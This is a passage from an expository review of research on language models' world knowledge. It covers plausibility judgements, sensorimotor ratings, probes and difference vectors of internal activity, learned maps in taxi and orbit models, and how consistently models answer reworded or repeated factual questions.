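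People sometimes made mistakes that a good model should not imitate. In one item, a bakery is north of Chao, who then turns around. Many people accepted that the bakery was now south of Chao, though turning around does not change compass directions. Other items had questionable official answers. According to one, it makes sense that Chao cannot see a cooler inside a car. People reasonably disagreed, because coolers are large and cars have windows. A score based on the official answers therefore does not exactly measure either factual accuracy or agreement with people.

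Details that should not matter affected models more than people. Each item came in five versions with different names, objects or places. For two models, accuracy varied by 7 percentage points between versions, compared with 2 for people. Models also did worse on longer items, while length made little or no difference to people. The differences between domains remained when Ivanova and colleagues accounted for length, word frequency and item design, so these features do not explain why spatial relations were so much harder than social ones.

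As in the study by Kauf and colleagues, prompting usually gave lower scores than log probabilities, even though each prompt included two worked examples. Many models gave the same rating to everything. With ties counted as failures, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 59 percent on the rating task, compared with 78 percent using log probabilities. MPT with 7 billion weights scored 2 percent, compared with 73 percent. This gap tended to be larger for smaller models, which suggests that following the instructions was a large part of the difficulty.

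All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores should not be taken as estimates for current ones.

### Closing the gap with people

More recent models can judge plausibility much better when asked. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) developed a system in which one language model writes sentences for psychology experiments and another checks them. The sentences come in sets of four that differ only in who performs the action. In one set, someone catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field, which is clearly plausible for a goalkeeper, somewhat plausible for a referee, somewhat implausible for a hockey player and clearly implausible for a ballerina.

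To find out whether a model could replace a human judge, Baghel and colleagues had eight undergraduate researchers place 120 of these sentences in the four categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.529 between two people and 0.530 between a person and GPT-5.1 set to a high level of reasoning. If judges use the four categories equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.53 means they agree on about 65 percent of sentences.

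On this task, GPT-5.1 agreed with people at least as closely as they agreed with one another. Its agreement with people was 0.821 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, while agreement among people was 0.806. Of the six recent models that Baghel and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the main test for replacing a human judge.

The hardest cases were those near the boundary between plausible and implausible. The best model was only 57 percent accurate on sentences in the "somewhat implausible" category, like the one about the hockey player. People's ratings also varied most for these sentences. On a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), the sentences had an average rating of 2.58, about halfway between the two middle categories. There may be no settled human judgement for a model to match in such cases.

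Writing the sentences was harder for the models than judging them. When GPT-5.1 wrote a set in a single attempt, all four sentences were in the right categories 52 percent of the time. With up to three rounds of feedback from the checking model, this rose to 87 percent. But the checking model was also GPT-5.1, so these figures may be too high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 43 to 89 percent with the same checker.

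GPT-5.1's agreement with people does not mean that pre-training alone is enough, because GPT-5.1 has had much more training than a base model, reasoned before answering, and worked from detailed instructions that psychologists had helped to write. The result also doesn't show that its probabilities would rank "guest" above "medication". The earlier studies measured the probabilities that base models assign to words, whereas this one measured a considered judgement, which is closer to what the human participants gave.

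### Sights, sounds and movements

People learn much of what they know about objects by seeing, hearing and handling them. Psychologists measure one part of this knowledge by asking people how strongly they associate a word with each sense or with movements of parts of the body. "Thunder" should get a high rating for hearing, for example, and "kick" a high rating for the legs. The average ratings are called sensorimotor norms.

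*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes how researchers obtain similar ratings from a model. They adapt the instructions for human participants and ask the model for a number, for instance from 0 to 5. They can then correlate the model's ratings with the human ones, or replace the human ratings with the model's in a statistical analysis and see whether the results change. Language models have produced good ratings of many other properties of words, but work by Xu and colleagues suggests that they may have trouble with sensory and motor ratings of isolated words.

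In their 2023 preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu and colleagues asked what such comparisons imply about human concepts. If a model trained only on text rates a feature as people do, language can provide that knowledge without direct experience; if it doesn't, experience may be necessary. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), a commentary on a later study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi consider language models a powerful tool for separating the contributions of language and the different senses.

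However, a model may have the relevant knowledge and still score low because it uses the rating scale badly, as many did in the tests of plausibility. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a recent study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. If that improvement extends to words that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models had probably already learned much of the necessary information from text. That would fit with Oneata and colleagues' finding that text-only models represented the properties of objects almost as well as models that had also learned from images. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed how the models represent the words, with the ratings supplying information that the models had not learned from text.

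## What can be read from a model's internal activity

A model may have learned more than its output shows, as seemed to be the case in some of the plausibility tests. Researchers have therefore tried to read information directly from the numbers a model computes while producing its output.

### Probes and difference vectors

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. In Llama 2, each list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. A probe, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used on the fictional biographies, learns from labelled examples to predict some property from these numbers.

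A difference vector is an especially simple probe. Researchers take pairs of sentences, for example one about an ordinary event and one about an impossible event. They run each sentence through the model separately, record the activity at the same point in both (often the final full stop) and subtract one list from the other. They then average the differences over all *n* pairs:

$$\bar{v}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right)$$

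Here $r_i^{+}$ is the activity for the ordinary sentence in pair *i*, and $r_i^{-}$ is the activity for the impossible one. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to one pair and keep what the pairs have in common.

To classify a new pair, researchers project each sentence's activity onto the vector by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the activity had only two numbers and the vector was (2, −1.5). A sentence with activity (5, 3) would score 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and one with activity (3, 2) would score 6 − 3 = 3, so the first would count as the ordinary event.

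The vector captures anything that consistently differs between the two sets of sentences. If every impossible sentence were also longer, the vector might measure length. A good test therefore uses new sentences that differ from the originals in as many irrelevant ways as possible.

### Chilling a drink with yesterday

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used difference vectors to answer the experiments in which models misjudged plausibility, such as by giving "medication" a higher probability than "guest". They divide events into four categories:

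- probable, such as chilling a drink using ice;
- improbable, such as chilling a drink using snow;
- impossible, such as chilling a drink using fire, which would break a law of nature;
- inconceivable, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, which makes no sense in any possible world.

In this scheme, a laptop buying a teacher is inconceivable because buying requires a living buyer. Kauf and Michaelov and their colleagues had called such events impossible.

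Lepori and colleagues used one dataset to make a vector for each of the six pairs of categories. Its sentences describe events such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable). They then tested the vectors on three other datasets, where a vector that only detected freezers or abstract nouns would fail. The first contained violations of biology, such as a person about to be born with two wings. The second paired an unlikely word that doesn't fit the topic ("The scientific research was funded by the traveler") with a word that fits the topic but makes no sense in the sentence ("microscope"). The third was the set with the teacher and the laptop.

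The 11 models tested came from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and the largest had 13 billion weights. In the five models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors were on average at least as accurate as sentence probabilities for every pair of categories tested, and sometimes much more accurate. Sentence probabilities did well on the laptop pairs but systematically favoured the wrong sentence in pairs like the one with the microscope. The vectors were reliable on both kinds, so the earlier failures on pairs like the microscope one came at least partly from using probability as the measure.

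In models with fewer than 2 billion weights, the vectors were less accurate, and probabilities were better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. The threshold is approximate because few models fell on either side of it and the smaller ones included all four versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

The distinctions emerged in the same order whether Lepori and colleagues compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or early and late stages in the training of OLMo 2. Models first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and last improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble telling the improbable from the impossible.

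People don't always agree on these categories, so Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors could predict the disagreement. They projected each sentence onto three of the vectors and fitted a statistical model that used the results to predict how many people would choose each category. When fitting the model, they left out the sentence being predicted. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, as the percentage of people who would call the event possible.

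| Someone is about to… | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94 | 62 | 97 |
| clean a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94 | 59 | 100 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |

Sentence probability barely distinguished these events, while the vectors gave an intermediate value for the event that people disagreed about. The comparison somewhat favours the vectors because they provide three numbers per sentence instead of one. But sets of three directions chosen at random or by a standard statistical method generally did worse than the vectors, so the extra numbers don't fully explain why the vectors did better than probability.

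### A map of the world

The best-known earlier study to use probes on world knowledge is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama 2 the names of about 40,000 places and recorded its activity at the end of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activity. They used the same method to predict dates, including the years in which historical figures died.

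The probes were scored on names left out of the fitting, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest Llama 2, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. More complex probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could score well even if the model's activity indicated only which country a place was in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from the labelled examples and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they left one country at a time out of those examples. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the average error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong point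 on the map. They considered this weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the tests with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Only averaging the vectors of the words in each name still gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Language models did considerably better, but mostly at identifying the right country or century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between people with the same name, matched the smallest Llama 2 on years of death.

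This is a strong objection to the idea that Llama 2 contains a map, but a much weaker one to the idea that it has learned where places are. If a model associates Lyon with French words and institutions, it has learned something true about Lyon, and much human knowledge of distant cities is probably no more precise.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models store facts that their answers don't reveal. They pair correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and define a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its internal activity. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the output.

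One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows scores for six possible answers from Gemma 2. The third column gives the model's probability of "True" when it is asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
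| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers can be paired, one of each, in eight ways. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, compared with five for the probability of "True" and three for the answer's probability. Gemma 2 would have answered "BMW" about three times in four.

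Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe's score was on average 40 percent higher than the best score based on the output, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 7.2 percent of the questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

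However, most of the models' errors were not of this kind. Their ordinary answers were correct 21 percent of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 24 percent, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32 percent, so the probe still scored a wrong answer highest for about two-thirds of the questions. Because the models had been instruction-tuned, the experiment can't show whether the gap arose in pre-training or later.

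Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most such knowledge can also be read from the model's output scores. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96 percent of comparisons. The model's own scores favoured "yes" over "no" more strongly for the valid conclusion in 89 percent. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and so did including four worked examples in the prompt. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe was less than one percentage point better than the output scores.

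A misplaced cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they measured rankings, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a ranking. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote free-form answers, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues' probe might therefore have partly learned what correct answers tend to look like, though this is harder to do when comparing answers to the same question.

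A probe for what a model knows can also differ from a probe for what it will answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained both kinds of probe on whether mathematical problems are solvable. Both performed well above chance, and they relied on different directions in the models' activity.

### Good predictions from a wrong map

Other researchers have found models that predict very well but seem to have an inaccurate representation of what they are predicting. In the main examples, one set of models was trained only on lists of taxi directions and another only on the coordinates of planets, rather than on ordinary text.

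In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "east". The models' top-ranked next move was legal nearly 100 percent of the time, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

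Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, even though it keeps no record of the board. They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

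The researchers drew a map that fitted the second model's routes, and it contained streets running in physically impossible directions. When they introduced detours by replacing 1 percent of moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 percent.

They also gave ordinary language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues leave the same seating plans open, a model should accept the same further clues after either set, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on this test. This is a failure of self-consistency in a model trained on text, though GPT-4 is now old.

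In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. The same search found Newton's law every time when it used predictions based on the true masses, positions and velocities.

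The failure may not be permanent. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that models of the same general type can learn Newtonian mechanics if researchers build in a few simple preferences that the prediction task did not supply, such as treating nearby positions as similar and relying on recent observations.

A model trained on text differs from the orbit model because its corpus states Newton's law outright. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three text-trained models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's path with ten of the force values filled in and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise that Newton's law applied before they could use it. Although the orbit experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct underlying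 theory, it is weak evidence about whether models trained on text have learned the theories that people wrote down.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activity, which is called steering, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Lepori and colleagues added their difference vectors to the activity of two models as they completed 30 sentences. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma 2 normally continued with phrases such as "tape measure". Its continuations included "telescope" with the vector for impossible events and "word" with the one for inconceivable events. The effect was uneven, and Llama 3.2 still had people hitting a ball with a "bat" under the inconceivable vector. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.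 They compared text written with the vectors only to text written without them, and adding any large enough vector might make a model's writing stranger. The test also shows only that the vectors can affect what a model writes, not that the model relies on them to judge whether an event is possible.

Gurnee and Tegmark similarly changed the activity of a single unit that tracked dates in Llama 2. This could change the decade the model gave for a song, film or book, but the unit is a small part of whatever the model uses to recall dates.

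Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, ran the most thorough test, using the taxi model trained on random routes. They made a vector for each intersection. In 200 trials, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's actual position and added the one for a different intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position in 93 percent of trials, compared with none without the change and only 8 percent with vectors for random intersections. They also recovered most of the street connections from the model's activity. So this model contains an accurate map and uses it, despite the impossible streets that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes.

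Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the model losing track of its current intersection. Its activity represents thousands of intersections in overlapping ways, and on long, unfamiliar routes the signal for the current one weakens until the signal for another can replace it. Most of these mistakes don't lead to illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar vectors. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. A model can therefore give incoherent answers even when its stored knowledge is sound.

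But a model of the same size trained on approximately shortest routes had no such map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position from this model's activity at only 17 percent of intersections, compared with 99.6 percent for the model trained on random routes. Random routes cover the streets in more varied ways, but the model trained on them also had about three times as many routes in its training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

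## Question tests with changed wording and direction

Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which the developers of most leading models don't give to outsiders, but researchers can still learn a lot from the model's answers. A single wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the fact or that the question failed to bring it out. The second explanation becomes more likely if the model answers a reworded version correctly. Asking in several ways also measures self-consistency, which the pre-training loss does not reward.

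### Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 sentence templates, such as "X was born in Y", for 38 kinds of fact. They replaced X with a name and had the early models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT choose Y from a list of possible answers. The large version of BERT correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar and a third template about his birthplace with Luxembourg.

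Their measure of self-consistency is the share of template pairs that give the same answer. Pauw's three templates form three pairs, and no pair matches. Across all facts with a single right answer, 61.1 percent of the large BERT's pairs matched, the best score of any model. The large BERT was right with every template for 29.5 percent of the facts and with at least one template for 65.7 percent. Counting a fact as known after one right answer, instead of requiring a right answer with every template, would therefore more than double the estimate of what BERT knew.

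Self-consistency varied widely by subject, from 44 percent on ownership to 92 percent on capitals. Consistent answers could also be wrong. BERT predicted Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in three different templates. A program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 100 percent on self-consistency but 23 percent on accuracy.

BERT did better than RoBERTa, although RoBERTa was trained on more text. Elazar and colleagues suspect this is because Wikipedia made up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, and RoBERTa's other documents may have contradicted Wikipedia. All these models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

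### Ten questions about one band

The most detailed recent study is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) and facts that it stored but can't recall (lost keys). The researchers took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and had a language model write ten questions about each, using web searches to remove ambiguous ones.

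One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. These were the ten questions about it.

| Questions | What the model receives | Right answer | What they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 completion | The Wikipedia text, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| 1 question in context | Nearly the same text, followed by a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
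| 2 direct questions | A short question asking which bassist formed the band, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson | Knowing |
| 2 reverse questions | A short question asking which band Paterson formed, in two wordings | Love and Money | Knowing |
| 4 multiple-choice questions | The four short questions again, each with four options | As above | Recognition |

The models answered each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question *q* is

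$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that avoid the question, don't count either way. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. Many models produce intermediate text, called thinking, before a final answer. A model might use thinking to work out a fact it had not stored, so they always tested encoding without it. They tested knowing both with and without thinking.

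Suppose a model completes the text about Love and Money correctly seven times out of eight, so it counts as encoding the fact. Without thinking, it then answers the two direct questions correctly six and five times out of eight, and the two reverse questions five and three times. Three out of eight is too low to pass, so the model doesn't count as knowing the fact without thinking. If it passes all four questions when it thinks, the fact counts as "recall with thinking". If it still fails any of them, the fact counts as a "recall failure".

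They tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google and graded more than four million answers. The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models. "Inference" covers facts that a model does not encode but can answer questions about when it thinks.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
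| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but did not know directly. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded slightly fewer facts, 92 percent.

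Figures from Calderon and colleagues imply that the smallest Gemma model directly recalled 6 percent of the facts it had encoded and the largest recalled 47 percent, so by that measure recall improved a great deal with size. The researchers nevertheless conclude that greater size mainly improves encoding and does not necessarily improve recall. They point out that recall failures became more common as the Gemma models grew, but a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest Gemma had encoded very few.

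### Is the gap built into the definitions?

A model needs to pass only one question to encode a fact but four to know it, so some gap between the two is inevitable. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing any question, and its results on different questions were independent. It would encode 99 percent of facts, because it would fail both encoding questions only 1 percent of the time. It would know 66 percent, which is 0.9 to the fourth power. The scoring rules alone would produce this 33-point gap, so it would not be evidence about recall.

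The published figures for GPT-5 show roughly how much the definition of knowing a fact matters, though results on the different questions are not fully independent. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent, both reverse questions for 74 percent, and all four for about 65 percent. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall would fall from about 35 percent to 17 percent, so roughly half of these failures come from also requiring the reverse questions.

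Whether that requirement is fair depends on what knowing means. Many people could name the bassist of a favourite band but would hesitate if given his name and asked for the band. The study did not test people, so it can't show whether models are worse than people at this.

Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other pass marks, up to 0.99. The leading models still encoded nearly everything, and thinking still recovered more than 10 percent of all facts, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.5. These repeats don't answer the objection about one success and four, because they all kept that rule. Their comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides, such as rare facts against popular ones, are better evidence.

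The encoding questions might also be too easy. A long passage about a Scottish band gives a model hints that a short question lacks, so the model might guess the missing words without having stored the fact. The researchers tried to prevent this by rejecting answers that the passage gives away. Their instructions give the example of an airline based in "Johannesburg, South Africa", where anyone could guess the country without knowing the airline. The smallest Gemma encoded only 14 percent of the facts, so the passages can't have made most answers obvious, although a larger model is presumably better at guessing.

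The passage is meant to help the model somewhat. If GPT-5 can supply a fact only in the middle of the Wikipedia paragraph that contains it, that fact may be like the details in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, which small models could reproduce within the biography's text but not recall from the person's name.

The figure of 95 to 98 percent applies to a favourable sample, so it does not estimate how much of the world's recorded knowledge a model has stored. The researchers chose Wikipedia because models were likely to have encoded its facts, and they wanted even small models to have a chance. Ye and colleagues tested names that appear exactly once in a training corpus and found much larger gaps, though in smaller models.

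### Rare facts and backward questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, the fifth from the least visited Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, the fifth from the most visited. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. The gap is 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, and the researchers argue that the main difficulty with rare facts has moved from storage to recall.

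In absolute terms, recall was the larger problem for Gemini 3 Pro, since it had encoded most of the rare facts it missed. But its encoding scores were close to 100 percent, so the scores for rare and popular facts could differ only slightly. Its failure rates differed much more. It was 11 times as likely to fail to encode a rare fact as a popular one, and only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall one. Rarity still has a strong effect on encoding, even though few of these facts were rare enough for it to matter.

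The researchers call a question "direct" if the answer comes second in the Wikipedia text and "reverse" if it comes first. All but one of the models did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5's gap of 9 points is far smaller than the gap in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, where models failed almost completely in the reverse direction. One would expect a smaller gap if the web states many of these facts in both orders.

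One objection is that the encoding questions have the same answers as the direct ones, so looking only at encoded facts selects facts that a model is likely to get right in the direct order. When the researchers included all the facts, reverse questions were still substantially harder. The gap also remained when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

The models' difficulty with reverse questions shrank or disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

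Another possible explanation is that models can answer a reverse question without having stored the fact in that direction. The options for the reverse question about Bobby Paterson include Love and Money. A model that can only go from the band to its bassist could consider each option, find that Love and Money leads to Paterson, and match him with the name in the question. Choosing the right option is therefore good evidence that a model has stored the fact, but weak evidence that it has stored it in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues' comparison of internal activity suggested that models store the two directions separately.

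### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points when the facts were rare and 11.3 points when they were popular. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct questions, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

The benefit of thinking is a little surprising, because the questions need no reasoning. In six models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking increased the number of questions they answered correctly in almost every attempt. More varied answers alone would not explain this increase, because they could turn no correct answers out of eight into two but would not make a model right nearly every time. The larger Gemma models had no such training. When the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, they produced at least one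 right answer more often but became less reliable.

A model might also work out the answer from other facts. If it knows that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, it could guess where Oasis played their first show. Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking helps a model recall a stored fact more often than infer it, since thinking recovered at most about 20 percent of the facts that models had not encoded. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The recovery figures also slightly overstate the benefit of thinking, because they count the facts that a model knows only when it thinks but don't subtract those it knows only when it doesn't.

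### Stable scores, unstable answers

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. But those tests compared overall results between wordings, so a model that lost ten facts when the wording changed and gained ten others would get the same score.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that models often answer a question differently when it is reworded. They tested 13 models, the strongest being GPT-4.1, on four existing sets of questions: SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions built around popular misconceptions), and GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematical problems). A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question. Two automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed that 92 to 98 percent of a sample asked exactly the same thing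 as the original. The researchers also removed randomness from the models' answers, so that only the wording could change them.

The table gives results for the strongest model and a small one, as percentages of questions. The "majority" is the most common result across all wordings of a question.

| Model and test | Correct, original wording | Correct, majority | Original and majority differ | Not all wordings agree |
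|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38 | 38 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76 | 75 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94 | 94 | 3 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion weights), SimpleQA | 1 | 1 | 22 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 (1.7 billion weights), TruthfulQA | 17 | 17 | 23 | 39 |

GPT-4.1's score on SimpleQA barely changed when the questions were reworded, but its results differed between wordings for 30 percent of the questions. Larger models were generally more consistent, and reasoning before answering also helped, but neither eliminated the inconsistency.

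These figures are an imperfect measure of contradiction, because they compare labels ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted") rather than the answers themselves. The small Qwen model got about 1 percent of SimpleQA right, so most of its disagreements must be between giving a wrong answer and giving none, which is inconsistent behaviour but not a contradiction about the facts. The labels can also hide contradictions. If a model gave two different wrong dates for the same event, both would be labelled "incorrect" and the pair would count as agreement.

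Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions that a model got right in at least one wording with the share it got right in all of them. The ordinary score falls between the two, because the original wording is included in both counts. In some cases, models could answer a further 30 percent of the questions in at least one other wording. The researchers treat this as a sign of knowledge that the original wording did not bring out. Some of the gain will be luck, since more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly.

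In another test, seven models wrote their own paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of them gave more correct answers, but most also gave more wrong ones because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9 to 12 percent, and its wrong answers rose from 40 to 68 percent.

### Right every time

Models can also give different answers to the same question, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects current models on tasks that most people find easy. Their 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

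The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped much less there than on text. The test is therefore good evidence that strong models are not fully reliable at simple tasks, but it provides little evidence of whether they give stable answers about facts. The researchers built each group around a prompt that at least one of five models had failed, so ordinary easy questions should produce fewer errors.

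### The same fact in another language

Translation changes the wording more drastically. It replaces nearly every word, often including names, and the model may have been trained on much less text in the new language.

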